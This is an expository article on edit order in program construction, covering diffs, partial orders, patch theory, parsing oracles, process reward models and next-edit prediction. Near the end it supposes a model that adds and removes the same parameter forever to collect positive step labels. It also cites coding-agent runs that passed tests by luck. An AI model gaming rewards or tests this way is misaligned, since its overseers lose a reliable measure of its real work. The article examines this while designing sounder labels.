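# Edit order and step correctness in program construction

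## How one program can have many edit histories

The edit history of a program is the sequence of changes that led from an earlier text, often an empty file, to the present one. Many different sequences can produce the same program. Two programmers can write the same forty lines in different orders, and one may save after every line while the other saves once at the end. These differences hardly mattered when people judged programs by their final text. They matter more now that researchers train language models to write programs edit by edit, and train other models to score each edit, because marking an edit as wrong requires some idea of which edits would have been right.

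### Edits, diffs and program states

An edit is one change to a program's text. Programmers usually read it as a diff, a list of removed and added lines named after the Unix command diff. According to *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for GNU's free version of the command, diff looks for runs of lines that the old and new files share and reports the groups of differing lines between them. Each contiguous group is called a hunk.

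Even listing the changes between two files involves a choice. Suppose the old file has the lines a, b, c and the new one has c, b, a. If diff treats c as the shared line, it deletes a and b above it and adds b and a below it. If it treats b as the shared line, it replaces a with c at the top and c with a at the bottom. Both diffs correctly turn the old file into the new one. Zhao, Bieber and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem in *Neural Networks for Modeling Source Code Edits* when they built synthetic training data from successive versions of a text. More than one set of edits led from each version to the next, so they used Python's standard diff library to pick one.

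A program state is the full code as it stands after some of the edits. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, convert between states and edits with a simple formula. They take a chain of states y₁, y₂, … that ends in the finished program y, and compute the diff Δ between each state and the next, starting from the empty program ε:

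(Δ(ε, y₁), Δ(y₁, y₂), …, Δ(yⱼ₋₁, y))

Applying these edits in turn rebuilds y. For every program in their training set, they generated five such sequences, all ending in the same text. They had to synthesize them because real edit sequences are scarce. Public archives hold commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save to a project's history, but these reflect how often someone saves code, which may have little to do with how they write it.

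An edit history holds more information than a single program state. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two histories that reach identical code after two edits. In one, the developer is adding an argument to a function and will probably change the call next. In the other, the developer is removing an argument and will probably change the definition next.

### Four edits, 24 orders

Take a function `fetch` that downloads a web page. Someone wants callers to be able to limit how long it waits, and makes four edits:

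```diff
-def fetch(url):
+def fetch(url, timeout=None):            # A: add the parameter
     check(url)
-    return download(url)
+    return download(url, timeout)        # B: use it in the body

-page = fetch(link)
+page = fetch(link, timeout=5)            # C: pass it at a call site

-fetch(url) downloads a page.
+fetch(url, timeout) downloads a page.    # D: update the documentation
```

The default value `None` means "no limit", so old calls still work after edit A. Four edits have 4! = 24 possible orders. Any subset of them can be in place, so the program has 2⁴ = 16 possible states.

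We now require every state to run, meaning here that the program can execute the call to `fetch` without an error. Edit D changes no code, so whether a state runs depends only on the other three edits.

| Edits in place among A, B, C | Does it run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | the old program |
| A | yes | the function accepts a timeout and ignores it |
| B | no | the body uses a name that does not exist |
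| C | no | the call passes an argument the function does not accept |
| A, B | yes | the old call falls back on the default |
| A, C | yes | the function accepts the argument and ignores it |
| B, C | no | the call still passes an argument the function does not accept |
| A, B, C | yes | the new program |

Five of the eight rows run. Each row covers two states, one without D and one with it, so 10 of the 16 states run. A valid order must put A before both B and C. Of the six ways to arrange A, B and C, only ABC and ACB do this. D can go in any of four places in each, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 valid orders out of 24: ABCD, ABDC, ADBC, DABC, ACBD, ACDB, ADCB and DACB.

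Edit B is therefore a mistake as the first edit but fine right after A. A label on B only makes sense together with the state B is applied to.

Some projects do require every state to run. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* that the Linux kernel guidelines require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series, because a developer hunting for a bug may need to test any point in the history. They used four existing methods to split 131 large patches, all written by a coding agent, into smaller commits. Depending on the method, 20.6% to 37.4% of the resulting histories contained at least one version that failed to run. Their check was lenient, since a version passed if the testing tool pytest could find and load its tests. Such a check would let B come before A, because Python does not look up the names in a function's body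 until something calls the function. The count of eight valid orders therefore depends on what "run" means.

### Partial orders and commuting edits

The example's only constraints, A before B and A before C, form a partial order. Planners, programs that search for a series of actions to reach a goal, have long used partial orders. Minton, Bresina and Drummond, in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, trace the idea to Sacerdoti's 1975 work, which aimed to avoid "premature commitments to a particular order". They call any complete order that respects the constraints a linearization, so the eight valid orders above are the example's linearizations. A fully ordered plan has one linearization, while a plan of n steps without constraints has n!. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the size of the change. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditFlow*, give the example of a real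 commit with eight hunks, which has 40,320 possible orders before any constraint applies.

The partial-order planner that Minton and colleagues analyse adds an ordering constraint between two steps only if they interact. Two steps interact if one needs a condition that the other creates or destroys, or if one creates a condition that the other destroys. In the example, A creates the condition "`fetch` accepts a timeout", B and C need it, and D needs nothing.

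Patch theory studies how changes to files combine. In *A Categorical Theory of Patches*, Mimram and Di Giusto (2013) start from the fact that collaborators who edit the same files share no common clock, so "patches are only partially ordered". If two people each change a file and then import the other's change, both should end up with the same file, unless the changes conflict. Darcs, a version control system built on these ideas, treats a project as a set of patches, whereas most such systems store a sequence of versions.

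Its central operation is swapping the order of two patches. In Darcs' *Glossary*, two patches commute if they can be reversed, with adjustments where needed, and still have the same combined effect. For example, if the first patch adds ten lines at the top of a file and the second modifies line 25, the second must modify line 15 after the swap. If two patches can't be swapped, the later one depends on the earlier one.

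By this test, all four edits to `fetch` commute because they touch separate lines, so all 24 orders are acceptable. *How to extend a patch theory to fully commute* (Cook, 2020) describes the states of n commuting patches as the 2ⁿ corners of a hypercube, where each edge adds one patch. In the example, this gives all 16 states. Six of them fail because of what the code means, which the patch theory behind Darcs can't detect because it works on text alone. The developers of Darcs acknowledge that if one patch adds a function and another calls it, their system will not find the dependency, and someone has to declare it by hand. A labeller must therefore get the partial order from another source, such as a parser, a run of the program, or the judgement of a person or a model.

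### Other cuts, other programs

So far the four edits have stayed fixed, but the same finished code can be divided into edits differently. The way a change is divided into edits is called its decomposition. If A and B are merged into a single edit, AB, the only remaining constraint is that AB must come before C. Three of the six possible orders are then valid: AB, C, D; AB, D, C; and D, AB, C. The code now never contains A without B. If a dataset stores AB as one edit, a model that writes only A will not match any recorded step, even though its step is correct.

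Splitting an edit into smaller ones can also break the program. If someone splits A into two edits, first adding `timeout` as a required parameter and then giving it a default, the old call fails between them because it is missing an argument. Sometimes no order works. Jiang and colleagues describe a patch in which one change replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a dictionary of storage backends, and another changes the default choice from `local` to `sqlite`. Whichever change comes first, the program looks up a missing entry and fails to load. Only merging the two changes into one edit keeps the program running at every step.

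If A, B, C and D can be grouped freely into successive steps, there are 75 ways to make the change. In 32 of them, the program runs after every step. Of those 32, eight take four steps, fifteen take three, eight take two, and one makes the whole change at once.

Real commits can also be divided in more than one way. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) combines each of 800 runs of consecutive commits from ten Python projects into a single diff and has coding agents split it back into commits. The median diff had 12 hunks across six files. Lin and colleagues hold that the task has "no single correct decomposition" and use the developers' grouping only as a reference. The best agent scored 0.46 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings (1 is identical, 0 is no better than chance). The score does not distinguish bad groupings from sensible ones that differ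 from the developers'. It probably reflects more than taste, though, because a second measure, based on which tests break when one commit is undone, ranked the agents in the same order without using the developers' grouping.

The final program can vary too. Someone might set the time limit once, on a connection object that every download shares, and leave the parameters of `fetch` alone. Neither edit A nor edit B would then happen. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), on models that generate programs from examples of inputs and outputs, introduces the term "program aliasing" for this. Any program equivalent to the reference should be an equally valid prediction, but standard training raises the probability of the reference text and so penalises the equivalents.

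Edit histories can differ in the order of the same edits, in how they divide the same change into edits, or in which acceptable program they produce. If only the order differs, a labeller can compare the edits as a set. If the change is divided differently, the edits no longer match one to one, but the labeller can still compare the finished text. If the finished programs differ, comparing text doesn't help, and the labeller has to check behaviour, usually by running tests.

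### Why label steps at all

Because many edit orders can lead to the same program, one option is to judge only the result with an outcome reward. This reward scores the finished program, usually by running tests, and ignores which edits the policy (the model that chooses each next edit) made along the way.

The best-known case for going further comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores unfinished work step by step, and compared it with an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether whole solutions are correct. When each model picked the best of many candidate solutions, the process reward model's picks were correct on 78.2% of the test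 problems, clearly ahead of the outcome reward model's. One reason is that a step label locates a mistake, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one somewhere. Another is that bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. The advantage is not universal, since an earlier comparison cited in the paper found the two kinds of supervision about equal on grade-school problems. The neutral label covered steps that were technically valid but poor suggestions, and it let the researchers put off deciding how to treat ambiguity.

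Tests are harder to pass by luck than a single numerical answer is to guess, but *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding-agent runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with blind retries, repeated breakage or no checking of the result. That share depends on the cut-off chosen for a quality score that partly measures similarity to other successful runs, so it is not a count of bad programs. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, uses a language model to grade the whole run against a rubric, on the grounds that a test result does not separate a robust fix from a lucky one. Another reason to score individual steps is that a single reward at the end of a long series of edits gives a policy little to learn from. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how step scores can supply denser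 rewards during training, and can also rank candidates or guide a search when the model is in use.

Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate them. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a model finish a solution several times from a given step and uses the results to compute a Monte Carlo label for that step. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. In the example, suppose a model continues eight times from the state in which only B is in place, and three of the finished programs pass the tests. The soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1, even though the program in that state does not run.

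In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) identify two problems with applying the method to code. Code has no obvious steps, so they treat each function as one. Monte Carlo estimates for partial programs are also noisy, whereas unit tests score finished programs reliably.

Making edit B first is therefore incorrect if every state must run, but its hard Monte Carlo label is "correct". Which judgment is right depends on what "correct next edit" means and on whether a label should record progress towards the finished program or the correctness of the edit itself. If labellers leave these questions unsettled, what does a reward model learn from their ambiguous labels?

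## Treating one order as the right one

The most direct way to define the correct next edit is as the one that comes next in a reference order. This order can come from a recording of a developer's edits or from a convention, such as working from the top of the file to the bottom. If edit B immediately follows edit A in the reference order, then B is the only correct edit after A.

### The case for a single order

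Such labels take little work to obtain because the history already contains them, and each step has exactly one. Nobody has to judge edits by hand or run any code. Running code is often impractical. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Next Edit Prediction*, compare text instead because the projects in their benchmark have complex dependencies and build configurations. Large numbers of edits are also available. Google's internal system keeps a snapshot each time a developer saves a file, and Zhao and colleagues derived 8 million edits by 5,700 developers from such snapshots of Python files.

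A history can also help show what the developer wants. In Zhao and colleagues' two histories with identical code, the call passes one argument too few. The developer could fix this by adding an argument to the call or removing a parameter from the definition, and only the past edits show which fix they want.

The same thing can happen with `fetch`. When only edit A is in place, a developer adding the feature to the old program will make edit B, C or D next. A developer removing the feature from the new program has already undone B, C and D, and will undo A next. The program runs after any of these four edits, so running it would not show which one is right.

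Experiments confirm that past edits help predict the next one. Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, trained a model on successive versions of Wikipedia articles and Python files. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was up to 11.3% lower than that of a version that ignored earlier edits. Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues (2022), in *Overwatch*, mined recurring sequences of edits from 335,687 file versions logged while 12 professional developers worked. In one such sequence, a developer adds a property to a class, then a matching parameter to its constructor, then a line that assigns the parameter to the property. Predictions from these sequences were right 78% of the time.

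A longer edit history does not always improve predictions. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests edits to developers at Ant Group. With one past edit as input, a version of the model reproduced 19.9% of the recorded next edits exactly. With three it reproduced 24.6%, and with five to nine between 20.9% and 22.8%.

### How next-edit models build and score their examples

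Lu and colleagues keep commits that have no deletions and at least two hunks, with each hunk at most five lines long and all of them within an 80-line span. They use the last hunk as the answer and the earlier ones as the history. They then use GPT-4o mini to discard commits whose last hunk does not follow logically from the rest. Of 154,019 commits, 3,211 remain.

The dataset treats the hunks of a commit as chronologically ordered. But a commit does not record the order in which someone typed its contents, and a diff lists hunks by their position in the file. The "next" edit is therefore probably just the lowest one in the file, so the labels reflect a top-to-bottom convention more than the order in which someone made the edits.

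Their strictest score, exact match, requires the output to equal the recorded next version. A partial match requires the recorded hunk to be among the model's edits, and a position match requires only the right place. On 210 hand-picked commits, Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 46.7% on exact match, 68.6% on partial match and 80.0% on position. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after fine-tuning on the dataset, scored 51.4%, 52.4% and 73.8%. The fine-tuned model did better on exact match but clearly worse on partial match. Claude often produced the recorded hunk along with further edits, which exact match counts as a failure. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Qwen to stop after one hunk, which reflects how the dataset divides changes into edits and is little evidence of programming skill.

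Chen and colleagues get closer to the real order by recording editing sessions. Each training example has the code and past edits at one moment as its input, and the location and content of the next edit as its label. Developers sometimes finish one task and start an unrelated one, so they use a language model to check whether the past edits make the next one predictable. If not, they train the edit-prediction model to make no suggestion.

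After ordinary training on these pairs, the model goes through reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the recording. A predicted location scores 1 if it matches and −1 otherwise. Predicted content scores 1 if it matches exactly, half its similarity to the recorded text if that similarity is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. The deployed model found the recorded location in 75.6% of the test cases where the developer moved elsewhere, and reproduced 27.7% of the edits exactly.

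Some newer evaluations relax the matching requirement. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tests whether a model can predict the next change a user will ask for in a conversation. The model gets credit if any of its first k guesses meets every requirement in the real request. In one benchmark from Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), each example has one or more reference suggestions that people scored as bad (0), acceptable (0.1) or good (1). A language model scores any suggestion that matches none of them. A separate group of examples tests whether the model avoids undesirable suggestions, since a correct edit may still be unwelcome when the model suggests it.

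### One derivation for each tree

Researchers on syntactic parsing met the same problem earlier. A transition-based parser reads a sentence word by word and builds a tree that shows which word depends on which. In "She reads books", both "she" and "books" depend on "reads". The parser keeps unfinished words on a stack and has three moves. It can shift the next word onto the stack, attach the second word from the top to the top word ("left"), or attach the top word to the one below it ("right"). Two sequences of moves give the same tree:

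- shift, shift, left, shift, right, right
- shift, shift, shift, right, left, right

A parser can build the same dependency tree for "she reads books" through two sequences of moves. In the first, it attaches "she" before it reads the word "books". In the second, it attaches "books" first. Both end by attaching "reads" to an artificial root. Cohen, Gómez-Rodríguez and Satta (2012) analyse a similar three-word example in *Elimination of Spurious Ambiguity in Transition-Based Dependency Parsing*, and use "spurious ambiguity" to mean that several derivations lead to one tree. The usual solution is a static oracle, a rule that turns each tree into one canonical sequence of moves, which a classifier then learns to reproduce. A rule that attaches words as early as possible picks the first sequence.

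A well-chosen convention makes the task easier. The static oracle in *Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with a Stack-Free Transition System and a Dynamic Oracle* (Coavoux and Cohen, 2019) also combines pieces as early as possible. This keeps the number of unfinished pieces small, so the parser has fewer options to score at each step.

A single order also keeps probability in one place. The probability that a model produces a program y is the sum over all the edit histories h that end in y:

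p(y) = Σₕ p(h)

Suppose a model gives each of the eight valid orders for `fetch` a probability of 10%, and gives 20% to one order that ends in a broken program. The correct program's total probability is 80%, but a search for the single most probable order returns the broken program. If the model had learned one canonical order, it could give that order the whole 80%. Adding up the probabilities of all the orders that produce the same program would also solve the problem, but Cohen and colleagues note that for many models this sum is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

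The drawback of this convention, according to Cohen and colleagues, is that a static oracle biases the parser against the other derivations but leaves them possible. They instead change the parser's moves so that each tree has exactly one derivation, and prove that this works for a large class of parsers. The equivalent for programs would be an editor that only allows work from top to bottom. That seems fairer than allowing other orders and marking them wrong.

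Another weakness, according to Coavoux and Cohen, is that a static oracle covers only the states along its canonical path, so the parser gets no training in what to do after it leaves that path. Dynamic oracles address this by giving the best moves from any state. For `fetch`, the order ABCD passes through five states, while ten states run. A model that begins with the documentation has made no mistake, but it reaches a state that has no label.

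Even recorded histories usually need some convention for ordering edits. Zhao and colleagues knew the state of a file at each save but not the order of the changes between saves, so they applied the changes from left to right. They called this assumption unrealistic and suggested that a model could instead infer the hidden order during training.

### What a perfect predictor can score

If developers use different orders, no model can always match the recorded one. Suppose the eight valid orders for `fetch` are equally likely. A perfect predictor has learned the four edits and these probabilities, and it always predicts the most likely next edit given those made so far.

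| Step | Best guess | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, which comes first in six of the eight orders | 75% |
| 2 | after A, any of B, C and D (one in three); after D, always A | 6/8 × 1/3 + 2/8 × 1 = 50% |
| 3 | either of the two remaining edits | 50% |
| 4 | the only remaining edit | 100% |

On average, 68.75% of the predictor's edits count as correct, and it gets the whole order right one time in eight. The other 31.25% count as wrong, although each keeps the program running and leads to the same finished code. A reward model trained on these labels would also learn from the mislabeled edits.

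The ceiling falls as changes get larger. With n edits and no constraints between them, the best guess is right with probability 1/n at the first step, 1/(n − 1) at the second, and so on. For a commit with eight independent hunks, the average is about 34%, and the probability of matching the whole order is 1 in 40,320. Allowing several guesses per step raises the ceiling a lot. For `fetch`, the average rises from 68.75% with one guess to 93.75% with two and 100% with three.

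Real developers have habits that make some orders more likely than others, so the true ceiling is higher. But a match rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of that ceiling. NES had a location accuracy of 75.6%, and some of the other 24.4% of its locations may also have been valid. In daily use, developers accepted 43.44% of the edits it suggested, while only 27.7% matched exactly in testing. Ambiguity probably explains some of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the two figures come from different situations.

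The NES reward for locations shows how this can affect training. After edit A, each of B, C and D comes next in a third of the cases. The best possible guess therefore earns 1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. This averages −1/3, so the model loses reward on average even when it points to a place that needs an edit.

A fixed order can also limit a finished tool. Developers can add the property, the constructor parameter and the assignment from the Overwatch example in any order, but Zhang and colleagues found that Visual Studio's hand-written feature handled only one order.

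All of this loss comes from variety in the reference orders. If every example follows the order ABCD, a model can learn that convention and score 100%. But the same labels are unfair when used to check a different model, or a person, that never learned the convention.

### Does the choice of order change what a model learns?

An arbitrary convention might only make the labels unfair, or it might also make the model worse. Researchers working on set-to-sequence models in the 2010s raised this question for sets, whose elements have no order even though a model has to output them one after another. Insertion models from 2019 can add new words anywhere in a text. According to *Reviser* (Diab, 2026), such methods usually need repeated passes over the whole text to allow this freedom.

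Masked diffusion models are a more recent test case. They start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. During training they see texts with random parts hidden, which amounts to averaging over every order π in which the tokens (words or pieces of words) could appear:

J(θ) = E_π [ Σᵣ log p_θ(x_π(r) | x_π(<r)) ]

Each term is the log-probability of the token filled in at step r, given those filled in before it. *Seed Diffusion* (2025) uses this formula to argue that such models waste training on many redundant or harmful orders, and adds a final training stage on selected orders.

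Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, examined whether models trained on all orders use this freedom when they write Python. They kept each model fixed and changed only the rule for choosing the next blank. The rules chose the leftmost blank, the blanks where the model was most confident, or a random blank. They then compared the syntax trees of the finished programs. Programs from the confidence rules usually had a close counterpart among 32 left-to-right samples for the same problem. Programs written in random order were less similar to those samples, even when they passed the tests. Other workable structures therefore existed, but the models rarely produced them under the confidence rules, even though they had been trained on every order.

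Their explanation is that a model may strongly favor a token without strongly favoring any one position for it. Suppose it gives the token `return` a probability of 0.3 at each of three blanks. The total is 0.9, but the model still chooses a routine continuation with a probability of 0.5 at one blank, and that blank is usually near the text already written. Kim and colleagues changed a seven-billion-parameter model so that it could insert tokens without fixing their final positions. The changed model moved back and forth between parts of the program. It solved more problems than the original on the HumanEval benchmark when given 16 attempts at each, and was about equal overall.

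There is no agreement on which order is best. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) argues that left to right is generally optimal if a model fills in one token at a time and can't change it later, because its predictions tend to be most confident near the left. That argument rests on what the paper calls empirical intuition, and it doesn't cover models that can edit. *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (Hong, Lee and Ye, 2026) trained a model to learn its order together with its content, and the model outperformed various other diffusion models on language benchmarks. How much order matters also depends on the type of model. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), left-to-right models became much less accurate when they had to give the answer before the reasoning, but diffusion models did not.

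Models that edit their own drafts also need a convention for labels. *Beyond Replacement* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) aligns each draft with the target text through a longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that both contain in the same order. It derives replacement, deletion and insertion labels from the parts that do not match. Several alignments can be equally long, as with the reordered lines a, b and c earlier, and the method uses one. The model scored 24.3 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, against 13.9 for a model that could only replace tokens. This comparison shows that insertion and deletion are useful, but it does not test one alignment against another.

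Reviser, a small language model that inserts tokens, moves a cursor, deletes the previous token or stops, provides the most direct comparison of orders, although it writes English prose, not code. Diab trained it on synthetic writing orders. For the first version, a program erased finished texts from random positions, and Diab reversed the log to make the training sequence. Later versions learned a "run-and-jump" order, which types the next token with probability 0.82 and otherwise jumps to an unwritten gap. After further training on this order, the 100-million-parameter model made 0.19 cursor moves per token instead of 0.47, and the perplexity of its text, measured with GPT-2, fell from 32.3 to 23.2. Some of that gain may come from the 609 million tokens of extra training.

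A second experiment removes this doubt. Diab gave copies of the first version the same amount of further training on the same texts, but in different orders. "Gaps filled" is the share of gaps in an unfinished draft where the model wrote something.

| Order used in further training | Moves per token | Perplexity (lower is better) | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 0 | 16.3 | 14% |
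| Keeps typing with probability 0.98 | 0.02 | 18.5 | 29% |
| Keeps typing with probability 0.90 | 0.09 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Keeps typing with probability 0.82 | 0.21 | 26.4 | 40% |
| Keeps typing with probability 0.70 | 0.22 | 28.7 | 42% |
| Random, with some junk insertions | 0.35 | 32.3 | 38% |
| Fitted to statistics of human writing | 0.01 | 17.0 | 18% |

The order clearly changed what the models learned. Mostly forward orders produced better text, which two language-model judges also preferred. Models trained on orders with more jumps learned to go back and fill gaps. Each row is a single run, and repeating one variant shifted its perplexity by about 2, so differences between neighbouring rows may be noise, but the overall trend is far larger.

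For code, the ability to go back may be worth some loss of fluency. A developer who starts by updating the documentation of `fetch` then has to return to the function's definition, and a model trained only on top-to-bottom orders would get no practice at this.

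## Accepting every edit that still leads to a correct program

A label can include every edit that still allows the program to be finished correctly, instead of just one edit. With only one edit per label, a developer who starts on `fetch` by changing its documentation may be marked wrong, even though that is a correct first step. At the start of `fetch`, the set of correct edits is A, B, C and D, and after each step it contains the edits that remain. The perfect predictor that matched only 68.75% of the recorded edits would score 100% against these sets.

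The main argument for accepting a set of edits is that an edit should be called wrong only if it did some harm. If two edits lead equally well to the same program, the result gives no reason to prefer either. Set labels also stay correct for a person or a model with different habits. A project that wants a particular order can still reward it separately, without teaching a reward model that all other orders are errors.

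This standard is more lenient than the one that gives eight valid orders. Edit B breaks the program if it comes first, but A repairs it later, so B still leads to the finished code, and all 24 orders pass.

### The dynamic oracle

Parsing researchers made this idea precise with the dynamic oracle. Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, presented one that gives a set of best moves for every state the parser can get into, even if it can no longer reach the correct tree. Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser*, state that a move is correct if the best tree the parser can reach after it is as accurate as the best tree it could reach before.

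Cross and Huang (2016), in *Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles*, write this as a formula for a parser that groups words into nested phrases. Here c is a state, τ is a move, τ(c) is the state after that move, and F₁(c) is the best score still reachable from c:

oracle(c) = { τ : F₁(τ(c)) = F₁(c) }

The F₁ score combines recall, the share of the correct phrases that the parser finds, with precision, the share of its phrases that are correct.

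Their example sentence is "I do like eating fish". Its correct tree has six labelled phrases, two of which cover "eating fish". The parser can shift the next word onto a stack or combine the top two groups of words there. Suppose it combines "like" with "eating". No later move can separate them, so both phrases over "eating fish" are lost. The other four are still reachable, but the best possible F₁ drops from 1 to 0.8, so this move is wrong. The parser can now either shift "fish" or combine "do" with "like eating". Both moves keep the four phrases reachable, so the oracle accepts both.

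A model can learn from such a set in more than one way. Ballesteros and colleagues train their parser to raise the total probability of all the correct moves:

p(correct | state) = Σ p(move | state), summed over the correct moves

Suppose a model has made edit A and gives the three correct next edits, B, C and D, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. These already total 100%, so training changes nothing. If D were the static label, training would push the model away from B and C. Another option, from *Yara Parser* (Rasooli and Tetreault, 2015), is to label each step with the correct move the model currently scores highest. Unlike a static label, both methods let the model keep its most probable edit order, as long as that order leads to a correct program.

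### What parsers gained

A parser has to make mistakes during training to practise recovering from them. Ballesteros and colleagues therefore sampled moves from their parser's predicted probabilities and used the oracle to find the correct moves in the states it reached. Cross and Huang did the same. The table compares static and dynamic training for parsers with the same set of moves. The first four rows, from Ballesteros and colleagues, give the percentage of words linked to the right word. The last two, from Cross and Huang, give F₁ as a percentage.

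| Task | Static oracle | Dynamic oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Word links, English | 92.08 | 92.66 |
| Word links, English, with pre-trained word vectors | 92.78 | 93.15 |
| Word links, Chinese | 85.66 | 86.07 |
| Word links, Chinese, with pre-trained word vectors | 86.94 | 87.05 |
| Phrases, English | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| Phrases, French | 83.18 | 83.31 |

The dynamic oracle scores higher in every comparison, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Ballesteros and colleagues got a larger gain by making unlikely moves more common during training. This raised the score in the second row to 93.56, removing about 11% of the static parser's errors. An older parser with different moves and a static oracle scored 93.04 on the same test, so part of that gain only makes up for a weaker starting point. Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, had earlier reported substantial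 gains across a wide range of data sets.

These gains may have little to do with accepting several moves. On development data, Cross and Huang's parser scored 91.38 with both the static and the dynamic oracle, and 91.64 when they added random sampling to the dynamic one. They also trained it on only one correct move in each state, never on several at once. Practice in recovering from mistakes probably explains most of the improvement. The parsing results are good evidence for labelling edits in states off the usual path, but weak evidence that labelling each state with a set of correct edits produces a better model by itself.

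### When edits can be undone

Ballesteros and colleagues' definition applies only if the parser cannot go back and fix an earlier decision. Under that condition, every mistake does permanent damage, and the oracle works by detecting that damage.

A programmer who can only insert whole lines is in a similar position. Suppose a model writes the new version of `fetch` into an empty file this way. The file can still become the target text if all its lines occur in the target in the same order. The model may insert the right lines in any order, but if it inserts `return download(url)`, without the timeout, it can no longer reach the target. If it could make smaller insertions, it could add the missing argument later. Which edits are correct therefore depends on the size of the insertions allowed.

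Whether reachability detects a wrong `return` line also depends on how the labeller judges the finished program. Even with whole-line insertions, the model could put the correct `return` line above the wrong one, which would then never run. The program would pass its tests with a useless line left in it, so reachability detects the mistake only if the labeller compares text or has some other rule against leftover code.

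Real editors allow deletion, so they can turn any program state into any program, if necessary by removing everything and starting again. The best reachable result is therefore always a correct program, and the formula accepts every edit, including one that erases the whole project.

A labeller therefore has to count the cost of reaching a correct program. Let d be the smallest number of edits between a state and the nearest acceptable program. An edit is correct if it brings the program one edit closer:

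d(after) = d(before) − 1

The old version of `fetch` is four edits from the new one. Deleting the line `check(url)` leaves it five edits away, because someone has to put the line back. The deletion is therefore wrong, and restoring the line afterward is correct.

*Learning Structural Edits via Incremental Tree Transformations* (2021) describes a similar oracle for a model that edits the syntax trees of programs. During training, the model applies its own edits, and the oracle compares each resulting tree with the target to find the correct next edit. If the model adds a wrong node, the correct next edit is to delete it.

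Counting edits works less well when several programs are acceptable. If the alternative design, which sets the time limit on a shared connection object, needs only two edits, d starts at 2. Edit A raises it to 3, because the developer must then either make B, C and D or undo A and make the alternative's two edits. The rule therefore rejects A, and with it the whole parameter design, only because that design needs more edits.

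A more tolerant rule would accept any edit that brings the program closer to at least one acceptable version. A is then correct because it brings the program closer to the parameter version, but undoing A is also correct because it brings the program closer to the connection version. A model could add and remove `timeout` forever and get a positive label for every edit. The labeller could prevent this by fixing the design after the first edit or by limiting the number of edits, but either would add another convention.

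Distance also doesn't measure what a developer learns from an edit. A temporary line that prints a variable may reveal the cause of a bug. The shortest path doesn't include adding and then removing that line, so the rule marks adding it as wrong even though it is useful.

### Which edits human tutors accept

Teaching software has used distances like these for years. When a student asks for help with an exercise, a hint system may look for the correct solution closest to the student's code and suggest an edit towards it. Price, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of the Quality of Data-Driven Programming Hint Generation Algorithms*, compared six systems that suggest next edits. They asked experts for a complete set of hints for each program state, whereas an earlier evaluation had asked for only the single best hint.

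They sampled 61 requests for help with two exercises in iSnap, where students build programs from blocks, and 51 requests from five shorter Python exercises. For each dataset, three of the researchers acted as tutors. They saw the student's code and its history, and worked in two stages:

1. Each tutor independently wrote every valid next-step hint they could find. A hint had to be relevant and useful at that moment, as small as possible while still understandable, and able to stand alone.
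2. Each tutor then judged the other two tutors' hints by the same criteria. A hint entered the accepted set if at least two of the three tutors considered it valid.

The iSnap requests had 1 to 11 accepted hints each, with a median of 5. The Python requests had 1 to 5, with a median of 2. Labeling only one hint as acceptable would therefore have meant rejecting four other acceptable hints for a typical iSnap request.

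The researchers used these sets to calculate a QualityScore for each system. A system gives each hint a confidence weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score for a request is the total weight of the hints that match the accepted set, and the final score is the average over all requests. If a system gives four equally weighted hints and three are accepted, it scores 0.75. A single accepted hint scores 1, so finding the rest of the set can't raise the score.

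To test this measure, the iSnap tutors also rated 252 machine-made hints directly as valid, partially valid or invalid. Weighted kappa between pairs of tutors ranged from 0.65 to 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three tutors gave the same rating to 166 hints (65.9%), and they discussed the rest until they agreed.

The automatic ratings matched 82.9% of these final verdicts, with a kappa of 0.78. The individual tutors' first ratings had kappas of 0.76, 0.78 and 0.85 against the same verdicts, so the automatic comparison did about as well as one tutor. This slightly overstates its performance, because the same people wrote the accepted sets and gave the verdicts, and the researchers had changed their rule for partial matches after an initial kappa of 0.64.

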